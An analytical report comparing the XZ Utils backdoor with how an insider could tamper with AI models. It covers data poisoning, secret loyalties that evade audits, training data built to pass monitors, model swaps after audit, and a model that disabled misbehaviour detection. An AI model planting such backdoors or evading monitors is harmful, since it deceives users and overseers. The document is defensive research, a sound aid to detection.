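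Kokkonis and colleagues look for backdoors in the running program. Their tool, Lily, fuzzes a new version for ten minutes and records the types of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. Lily raises an alarm when an input causes a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and that the old version did not make on the same input.

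Lily was tested on 13 programs, three with backdoors from real attacks and ten with backdoors made for research. It detected the backdoor in 90 per cent of runs on single commits and 83 per cent on whole releases. It raised false alarms in 0.2 per cent of runs on harmless commits and 4.3 per cent on harmless releases. Almost all the false alarms on releases came from two versions of one sound library.

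XZ Utils was not among the 13 programs, and Lily would probably have missed its backdoor. The payload stayed inactive outside sshd and accepted only commands signed with the attacker's private key. Random mutation has practically no chance of producing such a command. Kokkonis and colleagues acknowledge that such cryptographic checks can keep a backdoor inactive during fuzzing. They also warn that maintainers can often skip a project's automatic checks by adding a special command to a commit, so they suggest that code hosts run Lily outside the maintainers' control.

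### Fewer dependencies and more help for maintainers

Removing unnecessary dependencies works even if every reviewer is fooled. Distributions that did not patch sshd were safe from this attack, and systemd's March 2024 change would gradually have protected the others.

The attacker could have looked for another target, such as the package installers dpkg and rpm, which also use liblzma and have full control of a machine when they install software. Lins and colleagues suggest running such libraries in a separate process with few permissions, as browsers do with the code that displays web pages. This would make programs somewhat slower. Developers would also have to design the separation for each program, which the researchers see as the main obstacle.

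Paying maintainers and sharing their work affect the first step of the attack. Lins and colleagues argue that a financially secure maintainer has more time for review and is less likely to hand sensitive tasks to someone they cannot fully trust. If Collin had been able to work on XZ Utils during the day, "Jigar Kumar" would have had fewer delays to complain about.

But a grant in 2022 might also have made things worse. If a funder had offered to pay for a second maintainer, an obvious candidate would have been Jia Tan, who knew the code and had Collin's recommendation. Funding helps more if it pays someone the maintainer or funder already knows.

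### Looking for suspicious contributors

Three studies have searched the project's records for signs that might have given Jia Tan away.

Przymus and Durieux combined 1,020 commits with 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing-list messages, and checked 62 email addresses against lists of stolen accounts. They classified the messages and reviews by hand and used software to label each changed line as code, documentation, tests or translation. They produced a detailed history of the attack but did not build a detector, so there is no false-alarm rate. They suggest tracking how a contributor's expertise changes over time, but have not tested this.

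Welsh and colleagues analyzed commits, GitHub issues and mailing-list messages from 2008 to 2025. They measured the size and time of day of Jia Tan's commits, the tone of Jia Tan's messages, and the account's centrality in a network linking authors to the files they had changed. Several of these measures were unusual around the time of the backdoor. However, Jia Tan had also submitted harmless code at odd hours.

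The researchers also grouped Jia Tan's GitHub issues by features such as sentence length and punctuation. Two groups fitted the data best, which they think could mean that two people used the account. This is weak evidence, because one person may write differently when announcing a release and when arguing about a bug. The study compares Jia Tan mainly with Collin and gives no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how many honest developers would show the same signs.

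Of the three, only Nealon tested warning signs on a larger group. One search, for recent arrivals who merged their own work without review, found Jia Tan and three legitimate developers among 1,996 people. The other search was for people who had written a large share of a project's commits in a short part of its history. Jia Tan had written 17.4 per cent of XZ Utils' commits while active for 12.5 per cent of its history. Nealon set looser limits of more than 5 per cent of commits and less than 20 per cent of the history, and excluded anyone who had started more than four years earlier. This search also found Jia Tan and three legitimate developers.

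Only one of those developers, the new maintainer of PCRE2, appeared in both searches. Requiring both signs would have left two people to investigate, a promising result. But Nealon chose the criteria and limits already knowing Jia Tan's record, so finding Jia Tan is weak evidence that the method would find a different infiltrator.

The first search flagged four of almost 2,000 people, and three of the four were innocent, a false alarm rate of 0.15 per cent. The search covered 20 projects, so at the same rate per project, a search of 10,000 projects would flag about 1,500 innocent people. An infiltrator could also avoid the search by committing changes directly, without opening a pull request.

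Kokkonis and colleagues cite an earlier detector by Ganz and colleagues, which uses machine learning to find unusual behaviour in a project's history. It detected 15 of 19 attacks but had an average false-alarm rate of 10.75 per cent. If that rate applies to individual commits, the maintainers of a project with 1,000 harmless commits a year would have to investigate about 100 of them.

Practitioners have been sceptical too. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), a report on a meeting of software companies, concludes that there is "no silver bullet" for detecting malicious commits. At the government summit, participants said that the best way to write a malicious commit is to copy an example from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of programming errors, because anyone caught could claim to have made a well-known mistake.

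### The dispute over identity checks

Identity checks and contributor scores mostly burden honest people. Nealon points out that volunteers can have good reasons to use an alias or to have little other presence online. Lins and colleagues add that publishing the real names of people who work on privacy software could expose them to reprisals in some countries. Putting volunteers off does the most harm to small projects that badly need help, as XZ Utils did.

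An attacker with money can still pass identity checks. Lins and colleagues mention stealing a digital identity, deceiving the authority that issues it, and bribing or threatening a real person into lending theirs. A government can give its own agents genuine documents. Scores that reward contributors for regular, useful work over several years would have favoured Jia Tan.

Supporters can reply that identity checks are worthwhile if they make an attack harder. Some participants at the government summit argued that without identity checks, adversaries can easily use sock puppets. They also reported that some organisations already check every maintainer of the open-source software they use. Others objected that identity checks go against the nature of open source, where people can judge a developer's reputation and see how the software was made.

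As a compromise, Lins and colleagues suggest asking for proof of identity only when someone becomes a maintainer, so occasional contributors could remain anonymous. After an attack, investigators would have a person to look for and courts might have someone to punish, though Lins and colleagues concede that the laws courts would use are not usually applied to intelligence services.

There is a convincing case for checking the few people who can publish releases of software that most servers run. All of Jia Tan's known contact with Collin was in writing. A request to meet, even by video, would have forced the attacker to either present a person or make an excuse. For everyone else, the burden of checks seems too great. Contributor scores are better used to decide which code deserves a closer look, since a false alarm then takes some of a reviewer's time but doesn't damage anyone's reputation.

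### What had changed by 2026

Przymus and Durieux report that XZ Utils has gained a second main maintainer, a long-term contributor to both it and Gentoo, and that the project is more active than it was before Jia Tan arrived. Collin removed the ifunc code to keep the software simpler.

Other projects have closed specific gaps. OpenSSH 9.8, released in July 2024, can notify systemd by itself, so distributions no longer need to link sshd to libsystemd for this. Przymus and Durieux also list work on Autoconf, the tool that generates configure scripts, to check the syntax of small test programs. This would address the kind of error Jia Tan used to disable Landlock, a stray full stop. That error was in the instructions for a different tool, CMake, whose developers were considering a similar change. New tools include distro-backdoor-scanner, which audits a distribution's packages, and backseat-signed,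 which helps verify the link between a package and its original source.

Changes at code hosts are harder to find. GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts after the discovery and restored Collin's on 2 April 2024. In July 2026, Kokkonis and colleagues wrote that open-source development still lacked systematic defences against backdoors, and a checking service run by the code host was only a proposal.

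Funding has helped some projects. Alpha-Omega pays for security improvements in open-source software, and participants at the government summit praised its work on Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data-processing jobs. That work included auditing the packages Airflow depends on and finding or creating alternatives to some of them. The participants still saw a need to support small projects, including those that may not want to adopt new security practices.

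A US executive order in 2025 required machine-readable attestations recording where software came from, but a later order withdrew the requirement. A looser form from 2023, on which company heads declare that their companies follow secure practices, stayed in effect. One summit participant reported that some companies were making their projects open source just to avoid the paperwork. Participants could not agree whether the main problem in securing the systems that build software was unclear goals, missing tools or tools that nobody could use.

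Another, simpler safeguard is to wait before installing updates. The JavaScript package manager pnpm now has a setting that ignores releases below a minimum age. Waiting one day would have protected users from the malicious LiteLLM releases of 2026, which PyPI blocked within hours. For XZ Utils, users would have had to wait more than 34 days, and waiting would have worked only because Freund and other testers were already running the new version.

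## Which parts of the attack could be repeated inside an AI company

Getting into an AI company would be harder for an infiltrator than joining XZ Utils was for Jia Tan, but hiding a change once inside might be easier. A company knows who its employees are, pays them, logs much of what they do and can report them to the police. But it also trains its models in private, so outsiders cannot compare the inputs with the result, as Freund did with XZ Utils. After getting in, the infiltrator would earn trust through good work and use it to gain authority, much as Jia Tan did.

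### Getting in

Jia Tan needed only an email address and a patch. If Collin had ignored the patch, the attacker could have tried another small project with very little effort. An applicant to an AI training team has to pass interviews, show identity documents and give references. The field is also small enough that interviewers may know the applicant's former colleagues.

People using false identities have passed checks like these. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains office workers to recognise scams, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean with a stolen American identity as a software engineer for its internal AI team. The applicant passed four video interviews, and a background check found nothing wrong because the identity belonged to a real person. KnowBe4 noticed when the new employee's laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived.

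Many companies have hired remote workers who used false identities. In 2025 a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get remote jobs at more than 300 companies, partly by keeping their work laptops at her home so that the workers seemed to be in the US. These cases are good evidence that someone can get a remote job under a false identity. They are weak evidence that anyone would do so to alter a model, because the workers mostly wanted wages.

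An intelligence service can also recruit a real employee instead of creating a false identity. The US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged* describes staff who allegedly gave Saudi officials private information about Twitter users. According to the department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, those users included critics of the Saudi government. A jury convicted one of the employees in August 2022. A background check would have confirmed these employees' identities.

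### Earning trust and gaining authority

Once hired, a patient insider would earn trust as Jia Tan did, by being good at the job. The employer would pay the insider for years of useful work, which Jia Tan had to do for free. But the insider would have to keep up the pretence in front of colleagues and managers every day, whereas Jia Tan only had to do it in writing.

XZ Utils depended on one person who understood the code. An AI company has many more engineers, but only a few may understand a particular data filter or the code that scores a model's answers, and the rest have to trust them. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) suggest dividing the work on data filters among separate teams, so that no single insider learns how to get past all the filters. This could make the problem worse because, as they acknowledge, it would concentrate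 power in the few researchers who knew the whole system.

Sock puppets would be much less useful, because strangers cannot email a company's managers and expect them to promote someone. But an infiltrator might not need them. "Jigar Kumar" had to pose as a user who was tired of waiting, whereas an AI company already has real customers and competitors pressing it to move quickly. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in 2023. Outside evaluators had only three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025, though OpenAI may have tested it for longer. A shorter period before release gives staff less time to investigate odd results.

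Jia Tan gained several kinds of authority over XZ Utils, including control of the code, the releases and the bug reports. A careful company would give these to different people. Banerjee and Aarne want more than one person to approve any change to a dataset or filter, and any decision to deploy a model. They concede that many of their proposals slow engineers down, which discourages companies from adopting them.

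Outsiders know little about how far any company has gone in defending against insiders. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies describe these defences only to regulators, in confidence, because a public description could help an attacker. They also quote a February 2026 report in which Anthropic wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more investment in security than it had made so far.

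An infiltrator may gain as much from controlling warnings as from controlling code. Jia Tan became XZ's contact for Google's fuzzing service and so received its bug reports. An infiltrator at an AI company could seek a similar position on the team that tests models for hidden behaviour, where they could help decide which warnings to dismiss.

### Hiding the change

The XZ payload was hidden in test files that nobody could read and that seemed to belong there. Training data offers better cover because nobody reads the largest datasets in full, and a poisoned example can look like any other. According to Banerjee and Aarne, researchers have made poisoned data that got past an AI filter that had been told exactly how the attack worked.

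Poisoning training data also requires fewer components than the XZ backdoor, for which Jia Tan needed an altered build file as well as the test files. Poisoned data needs no extra instructions, because it affects the model's behaviour through normal training, like the rest of the data.

The effect of poisoning training data is hard for an attacker to predict. Jia Tan could build the library privately and check that the backdoor worked, but someone who poisons data cannot be sure that the company will train on those examples, or that later training will not undo their effect. The only way to find out is to train models, which takes a lot of computing time. An insider who did this on the company's machines would probably leave records.

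A model backdoor is also harder to restrict to the attacker. The XZ backdoor was useless without the attacker's private key, whereas anyone who discovers the word or phrase that triggers a typical model backdoor can use it.

In a separate essay, Banerjee doubts that a very broad backdoor would go unnoticed. If a model wrote insecure code whenever it saw signs of an American company, testers would probably find out before its release. A backdoor that responds to one obscure phrase is easier to hide, but it works only where that phrase appears. This is a serious limitation when the attacker cannot influence what the model reads. It matters less for an AI agent that reads emails and web pages, because an outsider can include the phrase in them, much as the XZ attacker could have sent a command to any backdoored server that accepted logins from the internet.

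An insider could instead change the weights directly. Banerjee and Aarne expect crude changes to be easy to detect, because companies save copies of a model throughout training and measure how well each one performs. But Banerjee would not be surprised if companies were moving too fast to check.

Swapping the whole model is the closest equivalent to altering a release tarball. Someone with access to the release system could substitute a poisoned model for the one the company had tested. To prevent this, Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly checking that the model in service has the same hash as the approved version. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. The check would expose a swap, but it would miss poisoning that happened before approval because the hashes would still match, just as the signatures on the backdoored XZ tarballs were valid.

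### Getting it released

Jia Tan had to persuade Linux distributions to adopt the backdoored version of XZ Utils. An AI company releases its own models, so an infiltrator would have no outside packagers to persuade. The model would still have to pass the company's tests, which may or may not reveal the tampering.

A tampered model could do harm before its release. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Delaney and colleagues explain that companies use unreleased models to work on their own code, security and research. A tampered model used this way could corrupt the data or code used to train its successors, and few people outside the company would have had a chance to examine it.

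A company that runs a model on its own computers could recover more easily in one respect. It can withdraw the model from everyone at once, whereas copies of the XZ backdoor were still on Docker Hub in 2025. Withdrawing the model would not repair the code it had written or the later models trained on its output. If the company had published the weights, it could not recall copies of them.

The company's engineers would have better evidence than Freund had, including the training data, earlier versions of the model and records of who changed what. But there would be far fewer of them than Linux users, and they might take an odd result to the person who caused it, as Fedora's developers did when they reported the Valgrind errors to Jia Tan.

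### Contractors and outside code

An attacker may not need a job at the AI company, because contractors supply some post-training data, such as sample conversations and ratings of a model's answers. Banerjee and Aarne want companies to examine this data with particular care, but think suppliers still need better ways to prove that nobody has tampered with it. A supplier's worker may face lighter checks than the AI company's own employees, but would usually contribute only a small part of the data and know less about how the company filters it.

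Some pre-training data is even easier to reach. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors, describes datasets whose files are spread across many websites. If the owner of one of those websites lets its domain name expire, someone else can buy it and replace the files. Anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the new files and may not notice.

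The XZ attack could also be repeated almost unchanged against a small open-source library that an AI company's training systems use. The 2026 attacks on LiteLLM showed that AI software can spread malicious code, though those attackers stole their access instead of earning it as the XZ attacker did. An attacker who got code onto a training machine would still need to know how the company trains its models to add a hidden behaviour without damaging the model, and employees learn this on the job.

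### Banerjee and Aarne's threat model

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on models into sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A sabotaged model might be less intelligent or more expensive to run. They describe three forms of subversion:

- **Political bias** worries them least, because testers can find it by asking repeatedly about sensitive topics.
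- **Backdoors** are already feasible and can stay inactive during testing.
- **Secret loyalties** are the most serious long-term threat in their view. A model with one would work for the attacker in many different situations, without waiting for a trigger. They thought that the models of early 2026 were not yet capable of this.

They expect companies to notice sabotage more easily, because companies constantly measure performance. Banerjee concedes that an attack might make a model worse in real use without lowering its test scores. Even if the scores fell, engineers might struggle to work out why.

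An infiltrator would have the greatest advantage in post-training. Anyone can publish text and hope that a company uses it for pre-training, but a filter may remove it or later training may cancel its effect. Published text can still change a model's behavior, even by accident. Banerjee describes how xAI's Grok 4 dropped its safety rules in response to "!Pliny", apparently because its training data contained so many posts by a researcher called Pliny. Post-training data is mostly private, so an attacker usually needs inside access to change it. That access may also let them study the filters and write examples that will pass. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably check post-training data less strictly than pre-training data, because they worry more about strangers on the internet than about their own staff.

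The argument about access is convincing, though it has exceptions. Some post-training datasets are public, and if a company trains on users' ratings, outsiders could influence its model by praising bad answers. Attackers could also get inside access without being hired. In the report's opening scenario, Chinese spies trick engineers into revealing their passwords, study the company's filters and then poison public code. That would be much faster than spending years as an employee. The claim about weaker checks is more doubtful, because Banerjee and Aarne give no direct evidence for it and post-training datasets are small enough for people to read a good part of them.

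Their assessment of who might attack is as follows.

| Attacker | How likely they think an attack is | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| States | Most likely | Strong motives, large budgets and a record of sabotage, though being identified would have diplomatic costs |
| Insiders | Moderately likely | Existing access and knowledge of gaps in monitoring, though the risk of prosecution deters some |
| Terrorist groups | Moderately likely to try, but less likely than states to succeed | Limited money and skill, which restrict them to crude attacks on public data |
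| Misaligned AI agents (those with goals their developers did not intend) | No rating, but possible in the near future | Growing access to company code, but probably not yet enough ability |
| Criminals seeking money | Not a leading threat | Theft and ransomware pay better for less effort |

Separating states from insiders makes insiders look less important than they are. Banerjee and Aarne note that the two overlap when a state recruits an employee. If post-training is the best place to attack, and attacking it usually requires inside access, a state will often need an insider or an insider's account. Defences against insiders therefore deserve a higher priority than "moderately likely" suggests.

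The historical record gives general support for ranking states first. Banerjee and Aarne cite Triton, malicious software that targeted industrial control systems. Banerjee adds Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, and a CIA operation that passed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran. These cases are good evidence that states will sabotage technology they consider important, but they don't help much in predicting whether a state would use a patient employee rather than a break-in.

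Prosecution may also deter insiders less than the ranking implies. American economic espionage law clearly covers people who work for a foreign government, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that settles whether computer fraud law covers an employee who subverts a model using access the company gave them. An agent who expects to be abroad before anyone notices has even less reason to fear prosecution.

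Their view of AI agents has become outdated the fastest. Delaney and colleagues already treat misbehaving AI and malicious insiders as the two main threats from models that companies use internally, and in July 2026 an AI agent used fake reviewers to push malicious code. An agent does not need to pass a job interview, and the threat of prison cannot deter it.

### What insiders are known to have done

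The public case closest to tampering with training involved an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Reese and colleagues, citing a 2024 Reuters report, write that the intern allegedly sabotaged model training by manipulating code and making unauthorised changes. ByteDance dismissed the intern but said that reports of the damage were exaggerated and that its commercial models were unaffected. If the allegation is true, even a junior employee could disrupt training, though giving a model a hidden behaviour that survives testing is much harder.

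In 2025 xAI disclosed two unauthorised changes to the instructions that its chatbot Grok receives before each conversation. In February an employee told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May someone bypassed the company's review process, and Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI did not name the person responsible for the May change. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, tighten its reviews and monitor the chatbot's answers 24 hours a day.

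Both changes were to plain text, which xAI could simply change back, and neither affected Grok's weights. Users also noticed the strange answers quickly. The May case is still relevant because one person got around an existing review process.

Other known insiders sought information. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced charges against a Google engineer accused of stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese companies. If the charges are true, he hid a serious conflict of interest from an employer with far more resources than XZ Utils had.

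The arrest of an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 also concerns information. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room on about 30 September. The company determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier. The engineer had worked there since July 2025 and was not authorized to attend meetings in that room.

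*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes the evidence in the criminal complaint. Cameras allegedly recorded the engineer near the room on several dates, and he allegedly asked a workplace tool where executives met. Someone using a chatbot account linked to his spouse also asked how to build an audio recorder.

The arrested OpenAI engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November to a single charge of intercepting conversations (凤凰网, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026). His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*, 2026). A judge first kept him in custody as a flight risk (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026), but in late November a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond (Deccan Chronicle, *US Judge Orders Release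 of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026).

The charge does not involve tampering with a model. Whether or not the engineer is guilty, the case illustrates how much easier it is to investigate someone at a workplace. The authorities arrested a suspect within ten days of someone finding the recorder, whereas nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan in more than two and a half years.

None of these cases is a known multi-year operation to alter a model. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that nobody was yet seeing hidden triggers in real attacks. Tests of models from public collections had found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. These findings are some evidence that such attacks are rare, but the programme's detection methods worked less well on large models, and the leading companies keep most of their large models private.

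### Executives who can override the checks

Most defences against insiders assume that the people in charge want those defences to work. Banerjee and Aarne warn that executives can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that might expose them. A chief executive already has the kind of power that Jia Tan took more than a year to gain over a small project.

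A rule requiring two people to approve every change to a training dataset prevents an engineer from acting alone. An executive, however, may be able to choose the second person or decide whether that person gets promoted. A tamper-resistant log would still record the change, but this helps only if someone outside the executive's control reads it.

Banerjee and Aarne think executives would be most tempted to give a model a secret loyalty if their company suddenly developed a far more capable one. An executive who did this could use the model to influence politics or pursue private interests while its users believed it was working for them.

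Executives seldom train models themselves, so they would need engineers to prepare the data and run the training, and any of those engineers could refuse or tell someone. Junior researchers have the necessary access and attract less attention, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, but they cannot override the checks as easily as an executive could. An executive and a researcher working together would be more dangerous than either alone.

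A secret can last a long time even when keeping it requires accomplices. Banerjee and Aarne mention the fraud at Volkswagen, which for years sold diesel cars with software that fully controlled emissions only when it detected a test. The software was much like a backdoor that stays inactive under inspection. Outside researchers helped to expose the fraud by measuring emissions on the road. AI agents could make such secrets easier to keep by doing work that would otherwise require several engineers.

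Tampering is also harder to define when the person responsible has the authority to order changes. A company can legitimately decide how its model discusses politics, much as a newspaper sets its editorial policy. Banerjee and Aarne think the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is already blurred. Secrecy is a reasonable place to draw it. If an executive has to hide a change from the board and customers, the authority to order it does not make it legitimate.

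Some of the people who check a model therefore need to be independent of the company's executives. Laws in California and New York require the largest AI developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. But Delaney and colleagues note that these laws set no minimum standard for safeguards. The companies also write the reports themselves, so an executive hiding a change could influence what regulators read about it.

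## Whether tampering with a trained model would be noticed

Freund found the XZ backdoor because it slowed down failed logins. A backdoor in a language model's weights probably wouldn't slow the model down, since a model does about the same amount of calculation for each word whatever its weights are. Someone would have to notice the tampering through a different side effect.

### Why nobody can read the weights

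A reviewer can compare two versions of source code, see which lines changed and ask what each change is for. A model's weights are harder to review this way because training adjusts them all together, and one weight can contribute to many unrelated behaviours. Comparing the weights before and after a week of training would show small changes almost everywhere, but would not reveal which ones came from a poisoned example.

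Direct edits to the weights are easier to detect. Banerjee and Aarne point out that if someone disables part of a model by setting weights to zero, the zeros remain visible. Random changes cause a sudden jump in the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text.

When harmful data goes through normal training, there are no edited weights to find and the model's checksum still matches. Whether anyone could notice the poisoning in the training loss depends on how much poisoned data the attacker needs.

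### How much poisoned data is enough

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones got proportionally more clean text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase, and ran each combination three times.

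At every model size tested, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. Without the trigger, the backdoored models wrote normally.

So little poisoned text would hardly affect the loss. Even if the largest model's loss on that text were ten times its loss on everything else, its average loss over the whole run would rise by about 0.0014 per cent.

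The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Here the trigger made models comply with harmful requests that they otherwise refused. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. This result is more relevant to an insider because an insider would have the greatest advantage in post-training.

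However, writing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and a model with 13 billion weights is small compared with leading models. The backdoors may also fade. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. The figure of 250 is therefore good evidence that large datasets don't dilute simple backdoors, but an attacker can't use it to work out how many examples a subtler behaviour would take.

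### A loyalty that seldom misfires

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tried to create a subtler behaviour, a secret loyalty that was active only in certain situations. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an openly available Chinese model, to encourage users towards extreme acts such as political violence, but only if the user already held extreme views and acting on them would help one particular politician.

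The training set contained 60,237 artificial conversations. Some taught the model when to behave normally by showing it refuse when the user held different views or when the act would have helped another politician.

In new conversations that met the conditions, the loyalty appeared about 70 per cent of the time at all three model sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations where the user's views did not meet the condition, and in at most 1 per cent of those about another politician. The models' answers to ordinary requests barely changed, so the usual tests of ability would have shown nothing odd.

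Lamerton and Roger also trained a simple backdoor for comparison, in which a set phrase made the model declare its love for the politician. The backdoor worked every time after about 900 training examples. After about 1,000, the model also made the declaration for 21 per cent of inputs without the phrase. That rate fell to 1 per cent by 16,000 examples.

Misfires like these are the closest equivalent to the half-second delay that Freund noticed. An engineer testing a copy saved early in training might see the model praise a politician for no reason, and even a 1 per cent misfire rate would be easy to notice in a chatbot with millions of users. A careless attacker would cause more misfires. When the narrow loyalty was trained without counter-examples, it appeared in 22 per cent of the conversations where the user's views should not have triggered it.

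### What audits found

A model audit is a search for hidden goals or backdoors in a finished model, based on its behaviour or its internals. Lamerton and Roger audited their models by behaviour alone. They questioned each model in five ways, such as asking directly about its loyalties or writing the start of its answer for it, and collected 30 responses with each method.

Auditors found nothing when they knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew which situation activated it but not whom it served. When they knew the name of the politician it served, the loyalty appeared in 0 to 17 per cent of responses, depending on the model and the technique. Petri, an AI agent that audits models by talking to them, also failed to tell the loyal models from normal ones when it wasn't given the name.

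The researchers then diluted the poisoned conversations with harmless ones, keeping the number of times the model saw poisoned examples at about 48,000. They also had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each mixture were.

| Poisoned share of the data | How often the loyalty appeared when it should | Poisoned conversations among those with the top rating |
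|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 1 of 3 |

Dilution made the loyalty harder to find by questioning. Even auditors who knew the politician's name got at most one revealing response in 30.

These audits used only ten prompts for each technique, and a company could do far more. But other evidence also suggests that audits work best on models that misbehave openly. In an exercise described on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic caught a model that switched off all detection of misbehaviour when asked to repair a safety monitor, but the exercise did not cover subtle sabotage. Anthropic expects backdoors from deliberate poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

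Auditors inside a company can also study the model's internals. Lamerton and Roger think this may work better, because earlier researchers detected some backdoored models with probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues used the questions behind one such probe to try to switch off the backdoors in 16 models. This worked no better than pushing the models' internal activity in random directions. Using the trigger worked better, but a defender would not normally know the trigger. Switching off a backdoor is a different task from detecting one, so the earlier results may still hold.

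Some other detection tools search for the shortcut that a fixed trigger creates inside a model. Kwon explains in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that a loyalty without a fixed trigger gives these tools nothing to find.

### Screening the data

Lamerton and Roger regard screening the training data as the first line of defence, because a single flagged conversation can start an investigation. Their figures support this only for heavily poisoned data. At the lowest dilution, about 12 of the 100 sampled conversations would have been poisoned, and the monitor gave five of them its top rating.

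A random sample of 100 documents would almost certainly miss the attack that Souly and colleagues studied. Their largest dataset would hold about 155 million documents if all were as long as the poisoned ones, and the sample would have roughly a 1 in 6,000 chance of including a poisoned one. A company would have to screen every document by machine. In each of Lamerton and Roger's three tests, the monitor also gave its top rating to two of the harmless conversations, or about 2 per cent. At that rate, screening 155 million documents would produce about three million false alarms. Screening a post-training set of 100,000 conversations would produce about 2,000, few enough for people to read.

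An attacker can also design training data to pass screening. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that an AI model, given enough attempts, could produce training data that passed a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses and still made a small research model misaligned.

Training code is easier to read than weights, but reviewers miss sabotage there as well. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026), a research digest, describes a test on 11 sabotaged codebases from AI safety research. The best AI auditor scored 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People with AI assistance did slightly worse.

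### Forethought's three situations

A provenance record is a tamper-resistant log of where data, code or weights came from and who changed them. It can reveal that data without a recorded origin went into training, which no test of the model would show. Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026) distinguishes three situations partly by whether a company has such a record.

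| Situation | What the company does | What an insider could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Tracks all training data, prevents anyone from swapping the finished model, and audits it | Supply harmful data that looks innocent, under a recorded name |
| Plan B | Prevents swaps and audits the model | Add data that nobody has recorded, and hope that the audit misses the effect |
| Plan C | Only audits the model | Replace the audited model with another |

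Forethought suspected that the leading companies were in Plan C, where an attacker could swap the model after the audit without poisoning any data. Better auditing cannot prevent such a swap, so Forethought would give Plan C only about 5 per cent of research effort. Moving to Plan B mainly requires ordinary security.

Plan B depends heavily on the audit. Forethought thought that behavioural audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of January 2026. Lamerton and Roger's results in May weaken that claim, at least for narrow loyalties. Forethought expected Plan B to be insufficient in the long run. It still wanted slightly more than half of research effort to go to Plan B, because companies may have nothing better if very capable AI arrives soon.

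Plan A would make an insider's work much harder because the company could compare the data used in training with the record and investigate anything extra. It could also re-examine the data if a model behaved oddly. According to *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer*, an essay on LessWrong, auditors in an earlier exercise identified a model's hidden goal after finding the training data that had implanted it.

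But a record of who supplied the data, like a signature on a release tarball, would only give investigators a name. Someone must still judge whether the data is harmful. The people who run the checks also need to be separate from those who supply the data, because *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that an attacker with access to training could compromise the monitor itself.

### Do defenders have the advantage?

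Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, argues that defending against secret loyalties is easier than defending against misalignment that arises by accident. The essay, published in May, gives five reasons:

- Defenders can carry out the attack themselves and learn what traces it leaves.
- Attackers will probably direct AI researchers to do the work, so a company can look for their instructions in its chat logs.
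- One attacker is unlikely to compromise every company, so models from different companies can check each other.
- Once a company has caught an attacker, it can keep that person out.
- The list of people and groups a model might serve is short. Banerjee estimates about 25 high-priority names, or 500 to 2,000 more if the list includes all insiders with access to training.

Banerjee calls the first claim weak because a method of attack may not leave a recognisable trace. The third claim may not stay true, since Banerjee thinks one company will probably pull far ahead of the others. It is also weaker if several companies train on the same poisoned web pages.

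The second is doubtful for a patient insider, who could prepare data on a computer outside the company. The fourth requires the company to identify the attacker, and nobody has identified the person behind the name Jia Tan. An employee would be easier to trace, but only if the company kept good records.

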